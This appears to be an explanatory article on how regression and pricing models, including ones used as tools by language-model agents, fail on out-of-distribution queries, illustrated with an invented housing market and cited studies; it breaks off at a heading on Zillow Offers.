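# Out-of-distribution queries to regression and pricing models, and how an agent should respond

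## What it means for a query to fall outside a model's data

A regression model predicts a number from other facts about a case, such as a house's price from its floor area and location. The facts are called features, or inputs, and the number is called the target. The builder fits the model to past cases with known features and targets (the training data), usually by searching for the formula whose predictions come closest to the recorded targets. The model then returns a number for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such an input is an out-of-distribution (OOD) query, and the accuracy that the builder measured beforehand is a poor guide to how accurate the model's prediction for it will be.

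Take an invented town where a broker has records of 100 home sales. The floor areas run from 60 to 200 m², with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. A straight line fitted to the sales gives

price = $50,000 + $3,000 × floor area in m²

and the actual prices scatter around that line with a standard deviation of $40,000 (the residual standard deviation). A home of 120 m² comes out at $410,000. Now a seller asks about a home of 400 m², for which the line gives $1,250,000. In this town, though, each further square metre above 200 is really worth only $1,500, so the true price is $950,000: $650,000 for the first 200 m² and $300,000 for the rest. The prediction is $300,000 too high, which is seven and a half times the usual scatter.

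### What a test score covers

To find out how good a model is, the builder keeps some past cases out of the fitting and compares the predictions for them with the recorded targets. These cases are the test data. Two scores are common. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, here in dollars. R² sets the model's squared errors against those of a crude rival that gives every test case the same number, the average target of the test cases:

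R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors of the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and below 0 for one that does worse than that. In the invented town, a random test set would give an R² of about 0.84, which would satisfy most people who build pricing models.

That score covers only homes between 60 and 200 m², because the records contain no others. In a hypothetical second town, each extra square metre adds $3,000 to the price of a home of any size. Its 100 sales could be identical to those of the first town, giving the same fitted line, MAE and R², yet a 400 m² home would be worth $1,250,000 in the second town and $950,000 in the first. No calculation on the 100 sales can distinguish the two towns. That requires a sale above 200 m² or someone who knows the local market.

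A model's applicability domain is the region of inputs where its predictions are reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) illustrates the idea with a linear model whose approximation holds for inputs from −1 to 1 and fails outside them. In practice, the boundaries of this region are not known beforehand. The broker can vouch for predictions from 60 to 200 m² but has no evidence either way about 210 m².

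A model can score well on randomly chosen queries and still fail on queries whose answers are higher than any it was trained on. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics problems into tables in which a program computes every answer, so the data contain no noise. A pricing rule is a simple example of such a computation: an item at $125, less a 20% discount, plus 8% tax, costs $108. From each table they took 128 rows, trained on 102 and queried the other 26, which were either chosen at random or were the rows with the highest answers. On the 100 tables made from school word problems, XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, had a median R² of 0.823 on the random queries and −4.06 on the highest answers. With 2,048 rows, the first figure rose to 0.993, close to perfect, while the second was still −1.48.

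The test is deliberately harsh. In the sorted version, 96.2% of queries have an answer higher than any in the training data, and a model built from this kind of tree cannot return a number that high. Real customers will send a milder mixture of queries, so these figures show that a score can collapse, but not how often it does. In 82.3% of the held-out queries, each main input, taken on its own, was still inside its training range, meaning between the lowest and highest values of that input in the training data.

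### Five ways for a query to fall outside

The 400 m² home is the simplest case, with a size beyond the training range. Predicting its price is extrapolation, and anyone who relies on the prediction assumes that the pattern continues where there are no data. Nothing in the town has changed since the broker collected the sales; large homes were always worth less per square metre. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and target stays the same.

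Suppose the broker now adds the number of bedrooms as a second input. The homes in the records have one to six bedrooms, with one or two in the small homes and five or six in the large ones. A query then comes in for a 65 m² home with six bedrooms. Both values lie within the training range, but no home in the records has both, so the query is an unseen combination. The home may be a boarding house, and there is little reason to think that sales of small flats and large family homes can predict its price.

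Definitions differ on where extrapolation begins when a model has several inputs. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) discusses a definition from King and Zeng that puts the boundary at the convex hull of the training data. With two inputs, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the training points on a chart. The six-bedroom flat falls outside the hull even though each of its inputs is within the training range. But the hull can also include regions with no data, and *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives the example of training points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. The paper on marginal effects instead suggests counting a prediction as extrapolation wherever training points are sparse. This definition is more useful for a pricing model, but somebody has to set the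 threshold for sparseness.

Queries that combine inputs in unseen ways can outnumber ordinary ones. In ecology, researchers use climate to predict where a species could live. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) compared the reference data for a model of an Australian shrub with the rest of the world. A check on each input separately would have passed the 10,785 places where every climate variable lay within the range of the reference data, but 6,617 of them (61%) had combinations that broke the correlations in those data. A map of the whole world is an extreme set of queries, and a broker's customers will be much less unusual.

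A query can also look normal but get a wrong prediction because a relevant condition is not an input. Suppose a 120 m² home has just lost its roof in a fire. The model has no field for fire damage, so it receives the number 120 and returns $410,000, the same as for the undamaged house next door. Sitting tenants, short leases and a planned motorway can cause the same problem. As long as such conditions are rare, or about as common among new queries as in the training data, they are part of the $40,000 scatter and the average error stays about the same, but the owner of the burnt house still gets a bad estimate.

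In the fourth case, the relation between inputs and price has changed. The town's main employer closes, and a year later homes of 120 m² sell for $330,000. The input for such a home is the same as before, but the line is now $80,000 too high. This is usually called concept shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates it with a city-centre flat whose price could have dropped sharply during COVID-19 although the flat itself had not changed. Property markets do change in this way. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) used 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023 to predict prices month by month, and found the shifts abrupt enough that choosing a model by its record over many past months worked poorly.

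When a model's inputs seem to relate differently to the outcome in a new population, the cause is often a missing variable, the same problem that can arise with a single case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained an XGBoost model on census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right for 81.7% of Californians and 71.4% of people in Puerto Rico. Adding a census column on how well a person speaks English raised these figures to 81.8% and 79.7%. Most of the apparent difference in how education and work relate to income came from the missing language variable. An agent should therefore look for relevant facts missing from the data when pricing a single home, and for unrecorded changes when the query concerns a whole market.

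Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how common the problem is. They looked at 169 pairs of populations, mostly pairs of places, between which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. For at least 80% of the pairs, they attributed most of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Their tasks were yes-or-no classifications, and the models moved between places more than through time, so the figure does not directly apply to house prices. But it suggests that a builder who guards only against unusual inputs will miss many of the failures that occur with tabular data.

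The fifth case is a wrong entry. Suppose somebody types the floor area in square feet into a field meant for square metres. A home of 120 m² is entered as 1,292, and the line returns $3,926,000. This error is easy to spot, since even the smallest home in the records would be entered as 646, far above the top of the range. Swapped digits are harder to spot, because typing 102 instead of 120 gives $356,000, which looks like any other price. An entry of 400 is ambiguous, and the model returns $1,250,000 whichever unit was meant. It could be a large house of 400 m², which is above the training range, or a studio of 400 square feet, about 37 m², which is below it.

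The five cases overlap in real data. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) reports an experiment with house sales from King County in the United States. Models trained in the standard way on homes built from 1900 to 1920 made much larger errors on homes from later decades. The later construction years were outside the training range, and the experiment also assumes that buyers price old and new homes by different rules. The effects of these two differences can't be separated using the error curve.

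In the strict sense, only inputs can be in or out of distribution, so a burnt house of 120 m² is an ordinary query. A wider sense that includes the burnt house is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a price, because the test score is no better a guide to the burnt house than to the mansion. A program can catch the mansion, the six-bedroom flat and the entry in square feet by comparing their feature values with the training data. Information about the fire or the closed factory has to come from outside the table.

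### The regression model as an agent's tool

An agent here is a system built on a language model that chooses and calls tools. AWS's *Extend large language models powered by Amazon SageMaker AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent issues a function call to an outside program when it needs an action or information that it does not have internally. The tool can be a search engine or a regression model. To use a regression model, the language model writes out the feature values in a fixed format, the regression model computes a number from them, and the language model receives that number as text.

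Chen and Bibi (2026), in *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)*, describe PitchCraft, a working system of this kind that their company, Legacy AI, uses to write proposals for its own clients. They write the procedure as two steps. The agent extracts a list of feature values, x = φ(z), from some context z, such as the transcript of a sales call. The pricing model then computes a price, ŷ = f(x). Each step can fail differently. The extraction φ can produce a wrong entry. It also discards everything in z that has no field in x, so an agent may have read about the fire and still send the model only the floor area.

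PitchCraft uses two agents that run on Google's Gemini. The first takes the transcript of a recorded call, looks up the client's annual revenue and background online, and has a language model score two things from 1 to 5: how urgent the client's problem is ("pain severity") and how hard the technical integration will be. The second agent fills in six features, including the type of technology (no-code, low-code or custom), and sends them to an XGBoost model, which returns a price. The agent then adjusts the price based on what it has read about the client and writes the full proposal. In an example from the paper, the model predicts $16,200 and the agent recommends $18,000, citing the client's revenue and the severity of its problem. Both are already inputs to the model, so the agent may well be counting them twice.

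The model is based on 70 records. Forty come from real deals, and the other 30 were generated by a language model and checked by hand by the model's makers. Chen and Bibi publish the ranges for the numerical features and the price.

| Feature | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's annual revenue | $8,105,790 | $100,000 | $250,000,000 |
| Estimated duration in weeks | 8.4 | 3 | 20 |
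| Pain severity (scale 1 to 5) | 3.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integration complexity (scale 1 to 5) | 3.9 | 2 | 5 |
| Project phase | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Price (the target) | $16,309 | $2,738 | $40,000 |

The model was trained on 56 of the records and tested on the other 14, and no client had projects in both sets. On the test records, the R² was 0.807 and the MAE was $3,688, or 22.6% of the mean price. Fourteen records are very few to judge by, although cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the training records) gave a similar R² of 0.816.

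A valid or in-range input can still fall outside the model's data. Both scores can be as low as 1, but no record has a 1 in either, so an agent can send a valid score that the model has no data for. For revenue, Chen and Bibi report a mean of $8.1 million and a standard deviation of $30.8 million across 70 records. This is only possible if one record is at $250 million and all the others are below about $90 million. A client with $150 million in revenue would pass a range check but fall in a gap with no training data. The table covers all 70 records, and the paper does not give separate ranges for the 56 training records. If the $250 million client is in the test set, the training range ends below about $90 million.

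Chen and Bibi describe no check of any of this. They advise generally that such a tool should return a confidence or a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) along with its number, but they list the lack of calibrated uncertainty among PitchCraft's limitations and leave intervals to future work. The first agent labels the revenue figure as low, medium or high confidence. This label rates only how reliable the figure is as a fact about the client, and a revenue of $150 million can be accurate and still have no counterpart in the data. They also note that the language model's scores may vary between runs, so the same call could give different inputs and a different price.

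The paper is a hackathon submission by the people who built the system, with no outside evaluation, so its claims about the benefits deserve some skepticism. Others use the same design. AWS has a guide to giving agents predictive models as tools, and Prior Labs' *Model Context Protocol* page offers a ready-made version based on TabPFN, a prediction model for tabular data. With that version, the agent only has to call the tool, and the vendor handles the machine learning.

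## What different models return outside their data

A regression model runs the same calculation on an unfamiliar 400 m² home as on a familiar 120 m² one, so its estimate for the larger home depends on the type of model. In the invented town, where the 400 m² home is worth $950,000, a straight line gives $1,250,000, a model made of decision trees gives about $650,000, and a Gaussian process can give $410,000. All three can fit the 100 recorded sales about equally well.

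### Lines, trees and Gaussian processes

The straight line's error grows by $1,500 for every square metre above 200. It is $15,000 at 210 m² and reaches the usual scatter of $40,000 at about 227 m². In this town, a query just outside the training range does little harm, but the harm grows with distance from that range.

A decision tree puts each home through a series of tests, such as whether its floor area is above 150 m² and then whether it is above 190 m². Each path ends in a leaf, whose value is the average price of the training homes that reached it. The fitting procedure picks its thresholds from the floor areas in the records, so no threshold lies above 200 m². A 400 m² home therefore follows the same path as a 200 m² home and gets the same value. That value is about $650,000 if the top leaf holds only homes close to 200 m², or nearer $620,000 if the leaf reaches down to 180 m².

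Random forests average many such trees, and XGBoost adds them up. Every tree is flat beyond its last threshold, so the average or sum is flat too. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) describe the effect as replacing the query's feature value with the nearest one in the training data. Some builders deliberately do this with other models, which is called clamping. Shen and Meinshausen add that flat predictions can be desirable because they stay within the range of prices people have paid.

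Tree models can also do worse than always predicting the highest answer in the training data. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on the rows with the highest answers, this crude rule had a median R² of −1.67, while the four tree methods scored between −3.35 and −5.22. A likely reason is that most of these queries had every main input inside its training range, and only the combination of inputs pushed the answer above the training maximum. The trees then grouped these queries with training rows whose answers were well below that maximum.

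A Gaussian process starts from an assumed average, the prior mean, and corrects it using the training cases, with more weight on those that resemble the query:

prediction for x = m + w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + … + wₙk(x, xₙ)

Here m is the prior mean, x₁ to xₙ are the floor areas in the records, the w's are weights fixed by the fitting, and k measures the similarity between two floor areas. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference in floor area and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. With a length scale of 30 m², the similarity between the 200 m² home and the 400 m² home is about 2 in 10 billion, and the other homes are even less similar to the 400 m² home. The corrections are therefore almost zero, and the prediction is effectively m. If the model's builder set m to the average price, the prediction is $410,000, which is $540,000 too low.

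This outcome depends more on the builder's choices than on the data. A longer length scale slows the return to the mean, and if the builder replaces the constant m with a straight line, predictions far from the data will follow that line.

The two low answers are also harder to notice. A price of $1,250,000 is far above anything in the records, so someone might question it. But $410,000 is the most typical price in town, and the largest recorded homes sell for $650,000, so a check on the output alone would pass both.

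### Polynomials and neural networks

A polynomial adds higher powers of the input to the straight line. Suppose the fit to the 100 sales includes the extra term $3 × (floor area − 120)². At 200 m² this term is worth $19,200, less than half the usual scatter, so it is hard to tell from the sales whether the term belongs. At 400 m² it is worth $235,200. The prediction is $1,485,200 if the term is added and $1,014,800 if it is subtracted, and chance variation in a few sales could determine the sign. Higher powers make this worse, because moving from 80 to 280 m² above the mean multiplies a squared term by about 12 and a cubed term by about 43.

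Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Each unit contributes a straight line with one bend. Far enough from the data there are no more bends, so the network's output continues in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope settles to a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. When they fitted straight lines to these predictions, R² was always above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to predict squares, square roots and cosines outside the training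 range, however well they had fitted them inside it.

For the 400 m² home, such a network extends the slope it has near 200 m², which is determined by only a few large homes. A slope of $2,500 per square metre gives a prediction of $1,150,000, while a slope of $3,500 gives $1,350,000.

Xu and colleagues also found that these networks extrapolate correctly when the true relation is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors grew much larger when they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one input constant. Property records rarely extend in every direction. Even if the model's builder centres each input on its average, a town where bedrooms increase with floor area has no data in the direction of small homes with many bedrooms. A network could therefore misprice the six-bedroom flat even if price were exactly linear in both inputs.

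The slope can also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict the level of one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the measurements with the lowest input values. They repeated the training ten times for each of several network depths, from three to nine layers. The networks fitted the training range about equally well but scattered widely beyond it, and the deeper ones scattered more. (A builder can turn this disagreement into a warning signal.)

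Networks that take images or text tend to behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that guess is the average target. Such a model pricing homes from photographs would drift towards the average price, $410,000, as the photographs became stranger.

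Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. Familiar inputs produce internal features that line up with the directions the next layer's weights pick up. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output comes mostly from the constants the network adds at each layer. Together, those constants are close to the best single guess. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network, and they do not yet know in general when the drift is reliable.

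These results probably differ from Xu and colleagues' because the kind of input is different. A floor area of 400 is larger than any in training, so the signal in the network grows, whereas a blurred photograph has pixel values in the usual range but activates the learned features less. An agent should therefore not expect a pricing model that takes only a table of numbers to fall back to the average on its own.

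### TabPFN

TabPFN, the model behind Prior Labs' ready-made tool, is a neural network trained in advance on synthetic tables. It takes the user's training rows together with the query and predicts without further training, so its behaviour outside the data depends heavily on that advance training. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts version 2 of the model to forecasting, reports that the forecasts stay within or close to the range of values already observed, even where the series is clearly rising. The paper explains that each synthetic table was split at random into known rows and rows to predict, so the values to predict usually lay within the range of the known ones. Nothing in the training rewarded continuing a trend beyond that range.

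*TabPFN* (2025), a paper that tests the model on a range of statistical problems, found the same flattening. The training data were 11 or 31 points on a known curve, with inputs between −1 and 1, and the predictions covered inputs from −4.5 to 4.5. Beyond the data, TabPFN stayed at roughly the last observed level, while a Gaussian process quickly returned to its prior mean of zero. The experiment reached 1.75 times the width of the training range beyond its edge, and the 400 m² home lies about 1.4 widths beyond the edge in the house example. On this evidence, TabPFN would price the home near $650,000, much as a tree model would.

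A newer version of TabPFN does better in at least one setting. On Cheng and colleagues' highest-answer queries, version 2 had a median R² of −1.34 and version 2.5 reached 0.76. When every answer lies above the training range, a model confined to that range cannot score above zero, so version 2.5 must have predicted values above it. Of nine machine-learning methods for tables, it was the only one with a positive median. But most of those queries had inputs within the training range, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a home twice as large as any on record. A builder who uses a hosted version of TabPFN should retest it at the edges of the training range whenever the vendor changes the model.

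A model can follow the trend and still miss the exact answer. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a prediction, rounded to a whole number, matched the true answer. Version 2.5's predictions matched for 39.5% of random queries and 7.8% of the highest-answer ones. Going from 128 rows to 2,048 raised the match rate by 22.5 percentage points for random queries and 0.4 for the highest-answer ones. Missing the exact answer hardly matters for house prices with a scatter of $40,000, which nobody expects to be predicted to the dollar, but it does matter for invoices, taxes and tariffs, where a rule determines the exact amount.

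### Why the stated uncertainty misleads

A prediction interval may not widen enough outside the data to warn the user. For a straight line, standard theory gives the exact width, so a builder can work out where the interval would fail to give that warning.

A fitted line always passes through the point of average floor area and average price. The prediction for a home of floor area x is therefore the average price plus the slope times (x − x̄), where x̄ is the average floor area. Both the average price and the slope come from a sample, so both have some error. Write σ for the scatter of prices around the line, n for the number of sales and s for the standard deviation of the floor areas. The average price then has variance σ²/n, and the slope has variance σ²/((n − 1)s²). The prediction multiplies the slope by (x − x̄), which multiplies its variance by (x − x̄)². The two errors are uncorrelated,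 so their variances add up to σ²h, with

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)s²)

The quantity h is the leverage of the query. For the 400 m² home, h = 1/100 + 280²/(99 × 30²) = 0.89. The highest leverage in the records is 0.08, for a home of 200 m².

Individual home prices also scatter around the line, which adds another σ² to the variance, so the standard deviation of the prediction error is σ√(1 + h). This is about $40,200 for a home of average size and about $55,000 for the 400 m² home. The larger home's leverage is eleven times the highest in the training data, which makes leverage useful as a warning sign, but its standard deviation is only 37% larger than the average-sized home's. Its 95% interval is about ±$109,000, from $1,141,000 to $1,359,000, which is far above the true price of $950,000.

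The formula accounts for error in estimating the slope between 60 and 200 m², which the sales determine well, with a standard error of $134 per square metre. It assumes the same slope applies everywhere else, but above 200 m² the true slope is $1,500 lower, about eleven standard errors away. With 10,000 sales from the same range, the interval would be more misleading, because it would shrink to about ±$79,000 around the same wrong price. In the hypothetical second town, where the line does continue, the original interval would be good.

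A Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but only up to the spread that the prior allows. If the builder matches that spread to the sampled prices, its standard deviation is about $98,500, which combines $90,000 from differences in floor area with $40,000 of scatter (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 95% interval is then $217,000 to $603,000. This range is fair for a random home from the records, but not for the 400 m² home, which lies outside them.

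Some forests also report a range, based on the training prices in the leaves the query reaches. For the 400 m² home, this would be the same range as for the largest homes in the records.

| Model | Prediction for 400 m² | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $1,250,000 | $300,000 too high | $1,141,000 to $1,359,000 |
| Trees | about $650,000 | $300,000 too low | about $572,000 to $728,000 |
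| Gaussian process | $410,000 | $540,000 too low | $217,000 to $603,000 |

The straight line's interval lies entirely above the other two, and none of the three contains $950,000. Each interval is valid only if its model's assumption about the region without data is true.

TabPFN's intervals widen much more outside the training range. In the experiment with curves in *TabPFN*, with a straight line and 31 training points, its 95% intervals contained 98% of the true values outside that range, compared with 72% for the Gaussian process. With a parabola, which gets steeper beyond the data, coverage fell to 68% for TabPFN and 8% for the Gaussian process, even though TabPFN's intervals were 28 times as wide as inside the range.

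Intervals can also be too wide to be useful. In the straight-line case, TabPFN's intervals outside the range were on average about three times as wide as the whole span of the curve inside it. The equivalent interval for the invented town would be more than $1.2 million wide. That reflects the uncertainty about the 400 m² home, but a seller can do little with it. The experiment also used artificial curves with a single input, so its coverage figures shouldn't be applied to a real market.

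### PitchCraft's sensitivity table

Chen and Bibi's PitchCraft prices projects with XGBoost, a tree model, so its predictions stay constant beyond the range of its training data. To check that the model had learned sensible relationships, they took a typical project (a client with $1 million in revenue, eight weeks, first phase, custom technology) and varied one score at a time while holding the other at 3. They report these approximate prices.

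| Score | Price as pain severity varies | Price as integration complexity varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,200 | $4,900 |
| 2 | $6,400 | $6,500 |
| 3 | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| 4 | $10,800 | $11,200 |
| 5 | $13,500 | $14,800 |

The first row conflicts with the paper's data summary, in which no record scores below 2 on either scale. A tree needs a threshold between 1 and 2 to price these scores differently, but the fitting procedure creates a threshold only where it separates some training records from others, and no records lie below 2. Chen and Bibi also required at least three records in every leaf, which rules out an empty one. Lowering a score from 2 to 1 therefore cannot change the price, but the published prices differ by $1,200 for pain severity and $1,600 for integration complexity.

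Something in the published figures must be wrong, but the paper does not show what. The minimum in the data summary could be a mistake, or the sensitivity table could come from a different version of the model or the data. Chen and Bibi treat the steady rise in the table as evidence that the model learned signal and not noise, citing a 2.6-fold price increase from the lowest to the highest pain severity and a 3-fold increase for integration complexity. If a score of 1 gave the same price as a 2, as it should, the increases would be about 2.1-fold and 2.3-fold, though the steady rise from 2 to 5 would still support their reading. Anyone with access to a tree model can run the same check by comparing the price at an input's lowest recorded value with the price at a lower value. The two should be identical.

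Under the three-record rule, every revenue threshold must have at least three training records above it. Any two clients with revenues above the third-highest figure in the training data therefore get the same price if their other features match. Only one of the 70 records is above about $90 million, so otherwise identical clients with revenues of $150 million and $5 billion would get the same quote. The model also prices a 40-week project as if it took 20 weeks, the longest duration in the data. An agent can't tell from the price alone that the model ignored the extra 20 weeks.

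### When extrapolation is defensible

Some predictions outside the data are sound, but only knowledge of how the target arises can justify them. For example, a painting firm could justify extrapolating its material costs to a wall ten times larger than any in its records, because each square metre needs the same amount of paint, which makes the cost roughly proportional to the area.

Cheng and colleagues' benchmark shows how much using the correct form of formula improves accuracy. They sorted the benchmark's tables by the simplest type of formula that reproduces the answers, and fitted several simple formulas to the 102 training rows. For the queries with the highest answers, the results table gives the percentage that each method got exactly right after rounding.

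| Method | Linear rule | Multiplicative rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line fit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-linear fit (for products) | 28.3 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 100 | 9.1 | 100 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 33.5 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

The scores are perfect partly because Cheng and colleagues assigned each table to a type by checking which formula fitted it. Still, 102 rows with low answers were enough to determine the formula for the high ones. With the wrong form, a formula fitted to the same rows answered almost no queries correctly. PySR, a program that searches for a formula on its own, correctly answered every query with the highest answers in 72 of the 100 tables made from school problems. It scored 69.8% on queries whose inputs were out of range, only a little below its 76.5% on the others.

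All of this depends on data without noise. With a scatter of $40,000 around every price, many formulas fit the 100 home sales equally well but disagree at 400 m², so a search cannot identify the right one. If a company's prices come from a fixed rule, such as a tariff or a discount schedule, the agent should apply the rule directly instead of using a model that approximates it.

Modelers can also build knowledge of the form into a neural network. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks, which work on objects and the links between them, could predict shortest paths and the motion of bodies under mutual forces in cases unlike the training data. This again requires someone who knows the process well enough to put the right nonlinear step into the architecture or the inputs, so that the network has to learn only linear relations.

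House-price models usually have to rely on weaker assumptions. Shen and Meinshausen measure how much an assumption limits extrapolation by the largest possible gap, at a distance δ outside the training range, between two curves that satisfy the assumption and agree throughout that range. For straight lines the gap is zero, because two lines that agree on a range agree everywhere. If the assumption is only that the slope stays between −L and L, the gap can reach 2Lδ. If it is only that the curve keeps rising, the gap has no limit.

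In the invented town, suppose the broker is confident that an extra square metre never adds or subtracts more than $3,000. At 200 m² beyond the range of the data, the typical price could then be anywhere from $50,000 to $1,250,000, a spread of $1.2 million (2 × $3,000 × 200). If the broker also knows that larger homes never sell for less, the lower end rises to $650,000. The true price lies within this narrower range. The tree predicts the lower end because it adds nothing for each extra square metre, and the straight line predicts the upper end because it adds the full $3,000. Knowing only that larger homes never sell for less, the broker could still tell the seller that such a home is typically worth at least $650,000.

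*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) develops this idea into a general method. It uses assumptions about the derivatives of the curve to compute a lower and an upper bound. The bounds coincide inside the data, where the analysis is the usual one, and separate outside it. A builder can add them to an existing model without replacing it. The bounds are only as reliable as those assumptions, which a broker can at least examine and dispute.

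Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, tries to estimate the curve beyond the range of the data. Ordinary regression assumes that noise is added to the output of the curve g: price = g(floor area) + noise. Engression uses models that add the noise to the floor area before applying the curve: price = g(floor area + noise). Suppose buyers pay for usable space, which differs from the recorded floor area because of lofts and layouts. A home recorded at 200 m² with the usable space of a 230 m² home then sells for the price of the larger one, so high prices near the edge of the data carry information about the curve beyond it. To use that information, engression fits the whole distribution of prices at each floor area, not just the average.

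Under this assumption, Shen and Meinshausen prove that the distribution within the training range determines the distribution everywhere, provided the curve is smooth and always rising and the noise has no upper limit. If the noise is added after the curve, the same conditions don't determine the values outside the range at all. Real samples are finite, so they give information for only a limited distance beyond the range. On the air pollution data, engression predicted well for some distance past the training range and then began to diverge. Shen and Meinshausen also show, for a class of quadratic models, that the method falls back to a linear fit if the noise actually comes after the curve.

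Engression would not make the 400 m² query answerable. At $3,000 per square metre, a scatter of $40,000 corresponds to about 13 m² of floor area. Even if all of that scatter came from differences in usable space, homes at the edge of the data would rarely be priced like homes more than 40 m² larger. The sales could therefore inform price estimates up to roughly 240 m², but not at 400 m².

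## How pricing models have failed outside their data

A wrong estimate for the 400 m² home does no damage until somebody offers to trade at that price. The other party, who often has better information about the item than the model's inputs contain, then decides whether to accept. Sellers reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so the errors in completed trades are mostly ones that lose money for the model's user.

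### The winner's curse

Suppose the broker in the invented town starts buying homes and offers each owner exactly what the model predicts. The offer is the home's true value plus an error e, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, then, the offers are right. But the owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value, so a sale goes through only when e is positive. This happens half the time. Restricting the distribution to its positive half doubles the density there, so the average error among completed sales is

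average overpayment = 2 ∫₀^∞ e × (1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(−e²/2σ²) de = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

When σ is $40,000, the broker overpays by an average of $32,000 per home, even though the model's average error is zero. This effect is called the winner's curse. Errors are larger for homes unlike those in the records, and if σ is $150,000, the average overpayment is $120,000. Any systematic error adds to that. The owner of the 400 m² home would accept an offer based on the straight line and gain $300,000.

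Test scores don't show this loss, because a random test set includes homes whose owners would have refused an offer. A company that sells has the same problem in reverse, because clients are more likely to sign a quote from a system like PitchCraft if it is too low.

The loss depends on how much the owners know. The average overpayment falls to about $23,000 if each owner has only a private estimate that is as noisy as the broker's and independent of it, and to zero if the owners' decisions are unrelated to true value.

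The broker could offer less than the model's estimate. This works only if some owners will sell below true value, so suppose every owner will accept as little as $20,000 below it in return for a quick sale. If the broker offers $20,000 below the estimate, it still loses an average of $12,000 per home it buys, because owners again accept only when e is positive, and the average error on those homes is again $32,000. To break even, the broker has to offer about $65,000 below the estimate, and then only 13% of owners accept.

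That discount fails for unfamiliar homes. If σ is $150,000 for them, 38% of their owners accept the discounted offer, and the broker overpays by about $85,000 on each purchase. If one request in ten is for an unfamiliar home, about a quarter of the homes the broker buys are unfamiliar. A flat discount therefore puts a disproportionate share of the broker's money into the homes that the model prices worst. The broker would need a discount of more than $1 million to break even on unfamiliar homes. A larger discount would therefore not help much, and it is better to make no automatic offer on them.

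### When an agent searches for the best price

An agent can produce the same loss without any seller choosing against it. Suppose the broker tells it to find the best bargain among 100 homes, each listed at exactly its true value. The agent picks the home whose estimate from the model most exceeds its asking price. The largest of 100 normal errors averages about 2.5σ, so that home looks like a bargain of about $100,000 but is worth no more than its asking price. If ten of the 100 homes are unfamiliar, with σ at $150,000, the agent picks one of those ten more than 90% of the time.

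This is sometimes called the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how a procedure that optimises against a model can systematically exploit the model's prediction errors, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. An agent can do this without bad intent, just by comparing many options by their predicted values.

The danger is greater when the search lets the agent choose the inputs. Suppose the owner of a 200 m² home asks how large an extension to build, at a cost of $2,000 per square metre. The straight line values each extra square metre at $3,000, which implies a profit of $1,000 per square metre at any size, so the agent recommends the largest extension the plot allows. If that doubles the home to 400 m², the predicted gain is $200,000, but the extra space is worth only $1,500 per square metre, so the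 owner loses $100,000. The search itself led to the edge of the permitted range, without any customer asking about an unusual home. The same happened in AgentAM, an agent system covered in "Building the check into the agent's tool".

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when a model is used to choose a policy (a rule for deciding what to do in each case), accuracy, stability and calibration do not rule out spurious gains, even with data from a randomised trial. Eleven of the papers it surveys (21%) tested their prediction model on held-out data but then relied on the training model's own estimates of the chosen policy's benefit. The survey also warns that simple linear models may be more exposed to spurious gains than black-box ones.

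*Beating the Winner's Curse* proposes judging the choice by real outcomes that were not used in the search. The broker would score the agent's picks by what the homes later sell for. This gives a fair estimate of the gain, but it does not improve bad picks.

### Zillow Offers

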